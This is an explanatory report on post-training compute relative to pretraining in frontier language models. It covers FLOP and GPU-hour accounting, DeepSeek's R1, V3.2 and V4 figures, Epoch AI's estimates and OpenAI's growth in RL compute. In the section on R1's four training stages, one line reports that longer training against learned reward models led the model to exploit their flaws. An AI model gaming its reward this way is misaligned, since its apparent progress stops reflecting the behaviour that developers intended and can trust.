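# Post-training compute as a share of frontier AI training, and whether it could match pretraining

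## What post-training is and how its compute is counted

A large language model is a neural network with billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues documents fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training is all later training, and it turns the base model into a chat assistant, a problem-solver or an agent that uses software tools.

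Pretraining and post-training both use compute, which researchers usually measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. In 2022, post-training used about 2% as much compute as pretraining. Some developers now say it uses as much or more. Their descriptions are hard to compare because people draw the line between the stages in different places and measure in different units, and either choice can change the ratio severalfold.

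### From base model to finished model

Most later post-training recipes descend from the one in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked alternative answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a smaller network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. In the last step, reinforcement learning (RL), the model generated answers to 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each attempt the model makes during RL is called a rollout. A later shortcut, direct preference optimisation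 (DPO), trains the model directly on the rankings, without a reward model or fresh rollouts.

Where possible, the RL that now takes most of the compute replaces the reward model with a check that a mathematical answer is right or a program passes its tests. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) describes how this works in GRPO, a widely used algorithm. The model attempts the same question anywhere from a handful of times to hundreds, a grader scores each attempt, and the algorithm makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. Even a small question can therefore require the model to generate a lot of text.

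Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, describes how post-training recipes have kept changing. InstructGPT's recipe had three steps. The recipe for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, centred on large-scale RL. In 2026, developers commonly train several specialist models, each with its own fine-tuning and RL, and then train a single final model to reproduce what the specialists do.

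### Where the borders blur

Many developers now add a mid-training stage between pretraining and post-training. It continues next-token prediction on a smaller, better-chosen mixture that is heavy in mathematics, code and instruction-formatted text. *OctoThinker* (2025) places its compute between that of pretraining and post-training. Both that paper and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) note that mid-training has no agreed definition, and the second supplies a working one. Because mid-training keeps the pretraining objective and comes before the base model is finished, it is natural to count its compute as part of pretraining.

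Continued pretraining is harder to classify. A developer takes a finished base model, often someone else's, and resumes next-token prediction on new text. This uses the pretraining objective but happens after the base model is finished, so it could be counted as either pretraining or post-training. Other methods mix the two stages. InstructGPT's RL step included some ordinary pretraining text to keep the model from losing older skills. *RLP* (2025) instead uses reinforcement learning as a pretraining objective, so rollouts become part of what would otherwise be a pretraining compute budget.

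When a model is trained on text written by another model, the compute used to write that text may not be counted in anyone's total. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts a third more compute for a token the model generated itself than for a token from an outside expert model, because the expert's token was generated elsewhere. The effect on published ratios can be large. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, estimated in 2025 that the RL stage of Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining, and that of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning less than 0.01%. Both models had first been trained on worked solutions from other reasoning models, so their ratios are weak evidence of how much compute it takes to reach the same ability without such solutions.

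The specialist models in Lambert's 2026 recipe raise this problem within a single company. The final model could not exist without them, which is a good reason to count their training as part of its post-training, but a developer could also classify that training as research and report much less post-training compute. Laws that set compute thresholds also have to define which compute counts, and they do so in their own ways.

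### Counting the arithmetic

For every token that passes through a network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Reading or writing a token therefore costs about 2N FLOP, where N is the number of parameters. Learning from the token also requires a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs twice as much again. The total is 6N per token, so pretraining on T tokens costs roughly

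C = 6 × N × T.

Pretraining a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text comes to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, so the calculation counts only the parameters active for each token. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, uses these rules. The database records fine-tuning compute in a separate column, so a model's headline figure can leave out post-training.

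In RL, generating a token takes 2N and learning from it takes 6N, which gives the common rule of 8N per rollout token. Many RL methods also run a frozen reference copy of the model over the same text to keep the new version from drifting too far, which adds 2N. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts 10N with a reference model and 8N without. *sGPO* (2026) arrives at the same 10N but uses 12N to be conservative. *Planner-R1* (2025) counts only the learning step, because its training software does not report the rest. Compute figures for the same run could therefore differ by a factor of two, depending on the counting method.

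*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) puts a whole pipeline into one line:

C = 6N(T_pre + T_mid) + 8N·T_rollout + 6N·T_mix,

where the last term covers mid-training text that the researchers mixed into the RL stage. Since N appears in every term, it cancels when one stage is divided by another. What remains is a comparison of token counts. Under the 8N rule, RL matches pretraining once the model has produced three quarters as many rollout tokens as it read in pretraining. With a reference model, 60% is enough.

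The 8N rule assumes that the model learns from every token it generates, which is often untrue. If all attempts at a question get the same score, GRPO has nothing to compare and the software discards the group. It is safer to count the tokens separately, as 2N × tokens generated + 6N × tokens trained on. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) does this, and includes every failed attempt before a correct one in a problem's compute. In *Divergent Paths* (2026), which trained an 8-billion-parameter agent, generation used 89% of the FLOP and learning 11%, or about 24 tokens read or written during generation for each token trained on. Applying 8N to the trained tokens alone would have missed about 85% of the compute.

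Grading also takes compute, which these formulas leave out. A unit test takes almost none, but essays or research reports need a second language model as judge, which adds 2N for every token it reads, where N is the judge's own parameter count. Lambert says modern RL environments (the tasks, with their tools and graders) rely heavily on such judges, and cites an OpenAI figure of about 20% extra compute for monitoring what models write as they work. The formulas also omit the part of the computation per token that grows with the length of the text. This hardly matters for ordinary pretraining documents, but it may for rollouts of tens of thousands of tokens.

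### The ratio, the share and the 2022 baseline

The post-training ratio, r, is post-training compute divided by pretraining compute, so parity between the two stages means r = 1. The post-training share, s, is post-training compute divided by the total of both, so s = r/(1 + r).

| r | s | Total compute as a multiple of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.0% | 1.02 |
| 0.2 | 16.7% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 |

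The ratio r and the share s are nearly the same when they are small, so people used them interchangeably for years without harm, but they no longer can. If 50% is a share, "post-training is 50%" means post-training uses as much compute as pretraining. If 50% is a ratio, post-training's share is a third. The last column gives the error in any estimate that counts pretraining alone.

InstructGPT belongs in the top row. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports 3,640 petaflop/s-days for GPT-3's pretraining, 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for RL. (A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for one day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.) Counting both later stages, r is about 0.018.

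The ratio has since risen substantially. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1 is about 0.2, already near the middle row. Lambert reproduces an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their compute. In that estimate, pretraining falls from 67% of the total at the start of 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while post-training with RL rises from 5% to 55%. These are an outside firm's estimates, and they cover everything the two companies run, so dividing 55 by 7 does not give r for any particular model. Still, estimation error alone is unlikely to explain such a large shift.

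### FLOP, GPU-hours and dollars

A company pays for chips by the hour, whether or not they are busy. The link between hours and arithmetic is utilisation, the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves:

GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600).

Multiplying GPU-hours by the hourly price gives the cost in dollars. If both stages run on the same chips at the same price, the ratio of post-training to pretraining is the same in dollars as in GPU-hours. That ratio is higher than the ratio in FLOP whenever post-training uses the chips less fully than pretraining does.

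Generating rollouts in RL generally takes a larger share of chip time than of arithmetic. A model writes rollouts one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory again for each token, so its arithmetic units spend much of the time waiting. In pretraining and in the learning step of RL, the text already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens at once. Rollouts also vary in length, and chips that finish early sit idle until the longest one is done. *RollPacker* (2025) timed RL on a model of 14 billion parameters and found that generation took about 70% of the time in each step and learning took 21–23%. Under the 8N rule, generation is only a quarter of the arithmetic. If the model learned from every token, the chips must have been calculating nine or ten times as fast while learning as while generating.

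*Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) also reports that generation takes up most of post-training time, at 70–80%. In one workload, half of all GPU time was spent waiting for the slowest worker. *TAILROLL* (November 2026) found that overlapping generation with learning did not remove the idle time, and that generation still took 50–55% of each step on its main workload.

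For its cost estimates, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes utilisation of 15–35% in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. For RL, it gives 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix, which suggests how little anyone outside the companies knows about the real figure. If pretraining runs at 25% utilisation, equal GPU-hours mean r = 0.5 in FLOP when RL runs at 12.5%, and r = 0.2 when RL runs at 5%.

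Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, allows a check against real records. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured each stage of the family's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, Think. They do not report FLOP, but they give 18.7 billion as the number of tokens in the RL learning step. At 8N FLOP per token, that is about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. If the base model's training ran at the 30–50% utilisation that Epoch AI considers typical of large runs, its GPU-hours amount to 1.2 to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

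| Unit | Base model | Post-training | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 1,120,912 | 96,561 | 0.086 |
| Data-centre energy (kWh) | 1,514,671 | 98,464 | 0.065 |
| FLOP (rough estimate) | 1.2–2 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²¹ | 0.002–0.004 |

The FLOP row is too low because it leaves out discarded rollouts and the small DPO stage. Even a fivefold correction would raise r to at most 0.02, well below the GPU-hour figure. The energy ratio is lower than the GPU-hour ratio because the chips assigned to learning sat idle about 75% of the time, waiting for rollouts, and idle chips draw less power. Post-training looks larger still in calendar time. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports about 56 days from the start of training to the finished model, including about 9 days of post-training, which covered repeated runs and problems with an unstable cluster. The team then continued its best RL run for another 21 days to make version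 3.1, so r also depends on which release is counted.

All of these units are valid. Shen and colleagues prefer FLOP for studying how to divide a budget, because GPU time also depends on the quality of the engineering, but they accept that GPU time is a better guide to actual cost. A dollar figure for a company's "spending on RL" may also include items that add no GPU-hours. For example, RL environments mostly run on servers without GPUs, as Patel and AJ note, and developers pay people with doctorates to write questions and marking schemes.

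The value of r depends on where one draws the line between pretraining and post-training. Morrison and colleagues count mid-training, training on long documents and one round of supervised fine-tuning as part of training Olmo's base model. Counting all three as post-training would raise r in GPU-hours from 0.086 to about 0.16.

Counting experiments changes the ratio more. The GPU-hours, energy and FLOP given above for Olmo cover only final training runs, not the earlier trials and failures. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up only 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. For Olmo 3, experiments took 68.5% of all pretraining GPU-hours but 91–93% of those for RL. Including them multiplies pretraining by about three and RL by eleven or more, which raises the ratio of RL to pretraining roughly fourfold. A company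 that experimented in the same proportions could use as many GPU-hours on RL as on pretraining over a year, while the models it released had an r of only 0.25.

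## DeepSeek: the fullest public figures, from R1 onward

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of R1, has disclosed more about its post-training compute than most companies near the frontier. It has published chip-hours for each stage of R1 and a rough percentage for a later model, V3.2. Epoch AI's 20% estimate for R1 is far too high. By DeepSeek's figures, the same training used about 4% as many GPU-hours as pretraining, and probably less than half a percent as much FLOP.

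### The early estimate

Before R1, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, using only reinforcement learning for post-training. Both models start from the base model of DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. DeepSeek pretrained that base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming six FLOP per active parameter per token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that this pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips.

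When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it did not say how much compute the RL had taken. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* reconstructed the figure for R1-Zero from the training procedure, starting with the number of generated tokens:

steps × questions per step × attempts per question × tokens per attempt.

Charts in DeepSeek's paper showed about 8,000 training steps and attempts averaging about 4,000 tokens. The paper did not give the number of questions per step or attempts per question, so Epoch AI used the figures from earlier DeepSeek work, which were 1,024 and 64. Multiplying the four numbers gives about 2.1 trillion tokens.

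Epoch AI then counted 8 FLOP per active parameter for each token, which is the usual total but derived differently. V3's attention mechanism does so much arithmetic that generating a token at these lengths takes about 4 FLOP per active parameter, not 2, and the backward pass adds another 4. This brought the total to 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, a little under a fifth of pretraining compute. Assuming RL used the chips as fully as pretraining had, Epoch AI estimated that this cost about $1 million, compared with $5.3 million for pretraining V3.

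Epoch AI named the batch size as its biggest source of uncertainty. The error it had in mind, though, was a factor of two.

### What DeepSeek disclosed

DeepSeek published its own numbers in September 2025, in the supplement to the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800s, and R1 took about 80 hours on the same chips. The costs assume a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, and the last column divides the chip-hours by V3's 2.664 million.

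| Stage | H800-hours | Cost | r in GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 | 0.038 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 | 0.002 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 | 0.015 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 | 0.055 |

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) rounds the R1-Zero run to 100,000 chip-hours and describes it as 3.75% of pretraining compute. This ratio of chip-hours is compatible with a FLOP ratio of 20% only if RL did about five times as much arithmetic per chip-hour as pretraining, and it normally does less.

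R1-Zero's 100,000 GPU-hours were too few for Epoch AI's figure of 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, and an H800 is no faster, so 100,000 hours allow at most 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Eight-bit arithmetic, which DeepSeek used in pretraining V3, doubles that ceiling to 7.2 × 10²³, but R1-Zero would still have needed 85% of peak speed throughout, including the time it spent generating text. Epoch AI calculates that V3's pretraining reached about 23%.

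### Which assumption failed

Epoch AI got the batch size wrong. It assumed 65,536 rollouts per step, but Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in the *Nature* paper that each step used 512, from 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Training ran for 10,400 steps, somewhat more than Epoch AI assumed, so R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million rollouts in all, roughly a hundredth of the 524 million the estimate implied.

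DeepSeek shows the average rollout length only in a chart, but it capped rollouts at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and at 65,536 afterwards. If every rollout had run to its cap, the total would have been 0.21 trillion tokens, a tenth of the early estimate. A more realistic average of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens gives a total of 21 to 43 billion. At Epoch AI's 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, that is about 0.6 to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.2–0.4% of pretraining.

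So r for R1-Zero is about 0.04 in GPU-hours and 0.002–0.004 in FLOP. This gap, as striking as the one in Olmo 3's records, implies that R1-Zero's RL ran at only 1–4% of the chips' peak speed, depending on the average response length and which peak figure is used.

DeepSeek's settings suggest why. The system generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, scored them, and then learned from them in 16 steps, moving models out of the chips' memory between phases. The 10,400 steps therefore required 650 rounds of generation, or about one every 18 minutes. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek's public service produced about 50 tokens per second for each request. At that speed, one rollout takes 11 minutes to reach the earlier cap and 22 minutes to reach the later one. If one rollout in each round reached the cap, generating those rollouts would take about 143 of the 198 hours. DeepSeek predicted several tokens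 at once to shorten these waits, so the true figure may be lower. Still, a few very long rollouts could have kept much of the cluster idle for most of the run.

Epoch AI therefore made two errors that partly cancelled in its dollar estimate for R1-Zero. It overcounted rollouts about a hundredfold, and it assumed utilisation 10 to 20 times too high, having considered 5% for RL and thought it unrealistic. The dollar estimate was only five times too high, while the FLOP estimate was off by a factor of 50 to 100. The FLOP estimate is the one that spread, partly because analysts used R1 as a proxy for OpenAI's o1.

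### R1-Zero is not R1

R1-Zero reasoned well but was unpleasant to use. It mixed Chinese and English in its working, and it was weak outside mathematics, code and similar subjects. DeepSeek did not simply continue training it. As Guo and colleagues describe, R1 began again from V3's base model, in four stages:

1. DeepSeek collected thousands of worked solutions from R1-Zero, kept those with correct answers, had V3 and human annotators make them readable, and fine-tuned the base model on them.
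2. It ran RL on reasoning problems, with an added reward for staying in one language.
3. It used the resulting model to write about 600,000 worked solutions, added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, and fine-tuned V3's base model on the whole set.
4. It ran 1,700 more steps of RL, with general requests and learned reward models only in the last 400, because longer training against those reward models led the model to exploit their flaws.

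R1's ratio is 5.5% if R1-Zero's 101,000 hours are included and 1.5% if they aren't. A strict reading of "final training run" excludes them, because none of R1-Zero's parameters passed into R1. But the recipe depended on solutions R1-Zero generated, so the larger figure better measures the compute it took to produce R1 the first time. The smaller figure is closer to what it would take to produce R1 again using the existing solutions.

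Neither figure includes research. DeepSeek first tried its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model running on older A100 chips, and the cost table has no row for that work. Such trials can take a large share of the compute, as they did for *Olmo 3*, where evaluating the intermediate versions took still more.

### Costs that another model has already paid

DeepSeek also released a post-trained version of V3, a month before R1. The technical report lists 5,000 H800-hours for V3's post-training, or 0.2% of pretraining. During that stage, DeepSeek trained V3 on reasoning from its R1 series of models, which were not yet public. The 5,000 hours cannot include the RL that had taught those models to reason. DeepSeek later reused part of V3's fine-tuning data to train R1, and used V3 to edit and grade solutions.

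Fine-tuning on another model's answers takes little compute because the developer only has to train on finished text. The teacher's owner has already spent the compute for the RL that made the answers good and for generating them, including the wrong attempts it discarded. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models, made by Meta and Alibaba's Qwen team, on the examples from R1's third stage. The supplement lists 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total, and DeepSeek trained on them two or three times. For the largest student, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama, this training took 3.6 to 5.4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

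Epoch AI estimates that pretraining Llama models of this size took about twice as much compute as pretraining V3, so the student's r is below 0.1%. At 30% utilisation, the fine-tuning would take 3,000 to 5,000 chip-hours, compared with 147,000 for the teacher.

Nvidia also used R1 as the teacher model for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, and Microsoft used OpenAI's o3-mini for Phi-4-reasoning. Epoch AI calculated these models' low ratios as follows.

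Nvidia reported 140,000 H100-hours of RL for Nemotron Ultra. Assuming 30% utilisation, Epoch AI estimated this at 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Nvidia built the model from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose pretraining took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so r is about 0.4%. Nvidia used more chip time on this RL than DeepSeek did on R1-Zero. The ratio is low mainly because the base model took 12 times as much compute to pretrain as V3, and Meta had supplied that compute. If Nvidia's utilisation was as low as DeepSeek's, the FLOP ratio would be only a few hundredths of a percent.

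This also removes the apparent contrast between Nemotron Ultra at under 1% and R1 at 20%. Epoch AI derived one figure from chip-hours and the other from a guessed number of tokens. When both are measured in chip-hours, Nemotron Ultra's RL was larger than R1's.

Phi-4-reasoning had very little RL. Microsoft ran 90 steps, each with 64 problems and 8 attempts per problem. That makes 46,080 rollouts, less than a hundredth of R1-Zero's total. Epoch AI estimated from a chart that rollouts averaged about 10,000 tokens. For a model with 14 billion parameters, that gives about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or 5 × 10¹⁹ if generation is also counted. Either way, r is below 0.01%. Almost everything the model gained from RL compute came through the answers of o3-mini, whose RL OpenAI had paid for.

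There is no single correct way to account for a teacher model's training compute. Adding all of it to every student's total counts the same RL many times, but if every total omits it, that RL is never counted. An estimate of how much post-training a new level of ability requires has to include the teacher's compute at least once, because the first model to reach that level has no better model to copy. R1-Zero is therefore the most informative case here, though it may have had some help. DeepSeek acknowledges that V3's pretraining text included many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not add them deliberately, and there is no obvious way to estimate how much compute they represent.

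### V3.2 and V4

DeepSeek gave its next figure in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025). The introduction puts the post-training budget at more than 10% of the pretraining cost. A later passage gives the same 10% for RL alone, which would mean post-training as a whole took more. This is at least a rough doubling in a year from DeepSeek's own 5.5%, though it would look like a decline if compared with the early estimate of 20% for R1.

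Neither sentence gives a unit, although "cost" suggests chip-hours or dollars. If it means chip-hours, and if the comparison is with V3's original pretraining, 10% is about 266,000 H800-hours, or $530,000. Both conditions are uncertain. DeepSeek built V3.2 from a later version of V3 and put it through another 944 billion tokens of continued pretraining, mainly to adapt it to a form of attention that needs less compute. That is 6.4% as many tokens as V3's original pretraining. Counting this continued pretraining as post-training would raise a ratio of 10% to about 16%.

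A bigger uncertainty is whether the 10% includes the specialist models, which DeepSeek does not specify in either sentence. Before training the final V3.2, DeepSeek trained separate models for mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, coding agents and search agents, each with large-scale RL. It used their answers as training data for the final model, which then went through thousands of further RL steps. If the 10% excludes the specialists, the true ratio could be much higher, just as R1's ratio more than triples once R1-Zero is included.

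DeepSeek reported that performance had kept improving as the RL budget grew, and it expected increasing compute beyond 10% to help further. It also argued that open models lagged on hard tasks partly because their developers used too little compute for post-training.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) does not give post-training compute as a percentage of pretraining in its introduction, where V3.2's figure appeared, but it gives the size of the pretraining run. The larger model, V4-Pro, has 49 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens, which comes to 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times V3's total. Post-training compute would also have had to triple to keep the same ratio to pretraining.

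V4's post-training again starts with specialists, but DeepSeek changed how it combines them. For V3.2, the specialists generated answers and the final model learned from the text. For V4, the final model generates its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that the specialists assign to each token. If a specialist has as many active parameters (N) as the final model, each token takes 2N FLOPs to generate, 2N for the specialist to process and 6N to learn from. The merging step then takes 10N per token, the same as RL with a reference model.

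Under the 8N rule, V4-Pro would reach parity in FLOP at about 25 trillion rollout tokens, several hundred times as many as R1-Zero generated. Parity in GPU-hours could come much sooner, because R1-Zero's RL achieved at most about a tenth of the chip utilisation of V3's pretraining. At a tenth of pretraining's utilisation, 2.5 trillion rollout tokens would take V4-Pro as many GPU-hours as pretraining, though r in FLOP would be only 0.1.

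## OpenAI from o1 to GPT-5: growth in reinforcement learning compute

OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, four months before DeepSeek released R1, but has disclosed much less than DeepSeek about the training. Its most useful disclosure is that it used ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1, almost certainly counting only RL. This gives a rate of growth but no starting level, so outsiders can't work out r for either model. They can still estimate how long such growth could last, which is probably between one and two years.

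### Plans in early 2025

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that spending on RL was "small for all players". He said that raising it from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working quickly to raise it to hundreds of millions and billions. He put the training cost of Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars. Spending $1 million on RL would be a few percent of that cost, and spending $200 million would be several times it.

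The essay argues for restricting chip exports to China, and the forecast supported that argument. If RL was only temporarily cheap, DeepSeek's success with R1 didn't mean that chips no longer mattered. Still, Amodei's description of spending at the time has held up. DeepSeek later reported that R1 cost $294,000, which is within his range.

Planned spending in dollars converts only roughly into FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour, $200 million buys about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the rate DeepSeek achieved in pretraining V3, which is roughly the size of the largest training runs of the time. At the rate of R1-Zero's RL, the same money buys only about 10²⁵ FLOP.

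Dan Roberts, a researcher at OpenAI, described similar plans in a talk that May, available as a video, Sequoia Capital's *9 Years to AGI?* (2025), and as a Chinese transcript, *九年內實現AGI?* (2025). Roberts showed a diagram in which GPT-4o's compute was all pretraining, o1 added some RL and o3 perhaps a little more. Later there would be a great deal of RL, and eventually it would far exceed everything else. Roberts warned that the diagram was schematic and only its direction was right, so it should not be used to estimate a ratio. It also simplifies GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained on users' preferences with RL, as Patel and AJ note.

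Roberts then borrowed an old slide by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which pretraining is a large cake and RL is the cherry on top. OpenAI wanted to reverse the proportions, perhaps by keeping the cake the same size and making the cherry much larger than the cake. In terms of r, that means holding pretraining compute fixed while RL compute grows.

This was still a plan. A month later, Patel and AJ reproduced Roberts's diagram with the caption "Where the labs want to go" and judged that the companies were generally spending little on RL compared with pretraining.

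### From o1 to o3

When OpenAI launched o3, it showed a chart of scores on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, against training compute. On the chart, the final version of o3 had ten times the compute of o1, but the presenters did not explain what the compute axis measured.

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* concludes that the compute shown on the chart was probably RL compute alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had one ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored about 25% on AIME. If that were its total training compute, it would probably have done very badly. OpenAI would also have had to train many versions of o1 on top of barely started pretraining runs, and it is hard to see why it would do that.

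A later report, *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), strengthens this reading. It states that OpenAI built both o1 and o3 on GPT-4o's base model. If so, both had the same pretraining compute, and total compute could have risen tenfold only if o3's RL used at least nine times as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. That is very hard to reconcile with Patel and AJ's description of RL spending in June 2025.

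With a shared base model, r also rose tenfold from o1 to o3, but its starting value is uncertain. Epoch AI used R1 as a rough stand-in for o1 because the two had similar benchmark scores, and at the time it put R1's RL at 6 × 10²³ FLOP. In a separate list of large models, Epoch AI gives GPT-4o a low-precision estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. These figures imply an r of 1.6% for o1 and 16% for o3. Replacing the R1 figure with about 10²² FLOP, which DeepSeek's later disclosures suggest for R1-Zero, lowers these values to 0.03% and 0.3%.

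OpenAI may well have used more compute than DeepSeek. Epoch AI thinks o1 was probably the larger model, since it cost much more to run, and DeepSeek had fewer chips and so more reason to economise. But OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023 and might have learned to train them efficiently. On this evidence, r for o3, measured in FLOP, could be anything from well under 1% to tens of percent.

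### How long tenfold growth could last

Epoch AI's argument about the future depends less on the exact starting level. OpenAI released o3 about four months after o1, and tenfold growth every four months is a thousandfold a year, or 3 orders of magnitude. Total training compute at the frontier was growing about fourfold a year, or 0.6 orders of magnitude, so RL was catching up by the difference, 2.4 orders a year. If RL began at 1% of the total, two orders behind, it would catch up in 2 ÷ 2.4 years, or ten months. After that it could grow only as fast as the total.

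Epoch AI allowed for a tenfold increase in RL compute every three to five months. The table shows how many months RL compute would take to equal total training compute if the total keeps growing fourfold a year.

| RL compute at the start, as a share of the total | Tenfold every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 1% | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| 0.1% | 11 | 15 | 20 |
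| 0.01% | 14 | 20 | 27 |

In the middle column, a hundredfold error in the starting level changes the time needed to close the gap by only ten months. Epoch AI's starting level was off by about that much. Epoch AI compared R1's supposed 6 × 10²³ FLOP with a frontier of just over 10²⁶ FLOP, a gap of 2.2 orders of magnitude, which closes in 11 months. With 10²² FLOP for R1-Zero, the gap is four orders of magnitude and closes in 20 months.

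Measured in chip-hours, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 93 million H100-hours at 30% utilisation, while R1-Zero took 101,000 hours. That gap is just under three orders of magnitude and closes in 15 months. Counting from R1's release in January 2025, this gives April 2026, between the other two estimates of December 2025 and September 2026. If OpenAI was already ahead of DeepSeek, its date would have been earlier.

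Growth in RL compute would have to slow shortly before RL compute reached total training compute, because the total includes pretraining. Suppose RL starts at 1% of the total and grows tenfold every four months. After eight and a half months, RL and pretraining use equal compute, and pretraining compute has grown by about a third. If RL kept growing at that rate for another month, pretraining would have to shrink to less than half its size at parity. A developer that wants to maintain the quality of its base model would therefore slow RL's growth around parity.

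These dates are uncertain. The growth rate comes from a single step between two models, and release dates are a poor guide to when OpenAI trained them. The budget also isn't a hard limit on one run. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs used less than a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so the company could make a run several times larger by cutting back on experiments. But it couldn't do so repeatedly, because RL needs many experiments. A shortage of suitable tasks could also stop the growth before compute does.

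Budgets have grown far too slowly to remove the limit. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's spending on compute was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. At threefold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 25 months. This spending also covers running models for customers, so it is only a rough guide to training budgets.

Slower growth in compute could mean slower progress. In the curves that OpenAI and DeepSeek published, scores rose by roughly equal amounts each time RL compute grew by the same factor. If that pattern holds, a gain that once took four months would take about two years if it came from compute alone. Epoch AI acknowledged that better data and algorithms might have produced most of the gains, in which case the slowdown would matter less.

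### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Each whole-number version of GPT before GPT-5 used about 100 times as much training compute as the previous one. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to how little compute it now took to improve a model through post-training.

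Until reasoning models appeared, Epoch AI writes, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The new RL methods then made it possible to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. Its illustration uses round numbers:

| | Pretraining | Post-training | Total | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older post-training | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million | 0.01 |
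| Reasoning training | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million | 0.1 |

In this example r rises tenfold only because the base model is smaller, while post-training compute stays the same. A high r can therefore mean that a developer has cut pretraining, and r is a poor guide to the absolute amount of RL in different models unless the size of each base model is also known.

The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and Epoch AI says it varies with the benchmark. Part of the evidence for it comes from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, in which o1 does far better than GPT-4o on difficult science questions and competition mathematics, even though OpenAI had not used much more training compute to produce o1.

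The illustration also shows why OpenAI would spend additional money on post-training. In the top row, tripling pretraining would add $400 million, while tripling post-training would add $4 million, and Epoch AI thought the gain from post-training was at least as large. This cost advantage shrinks as r rises. Tripling post-training increases the total cost by 2% when r is 0.01, by 18% when r is 0.1, and by 100% when r is 1.

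OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, or kept training a smaller model until it had used as much compute as GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, neither was practical in the time available. Running RL at a new scale takes many experiments, which are slower on a larger model because every rollout takes longer. RL also needs tasks that people have to design and collect.

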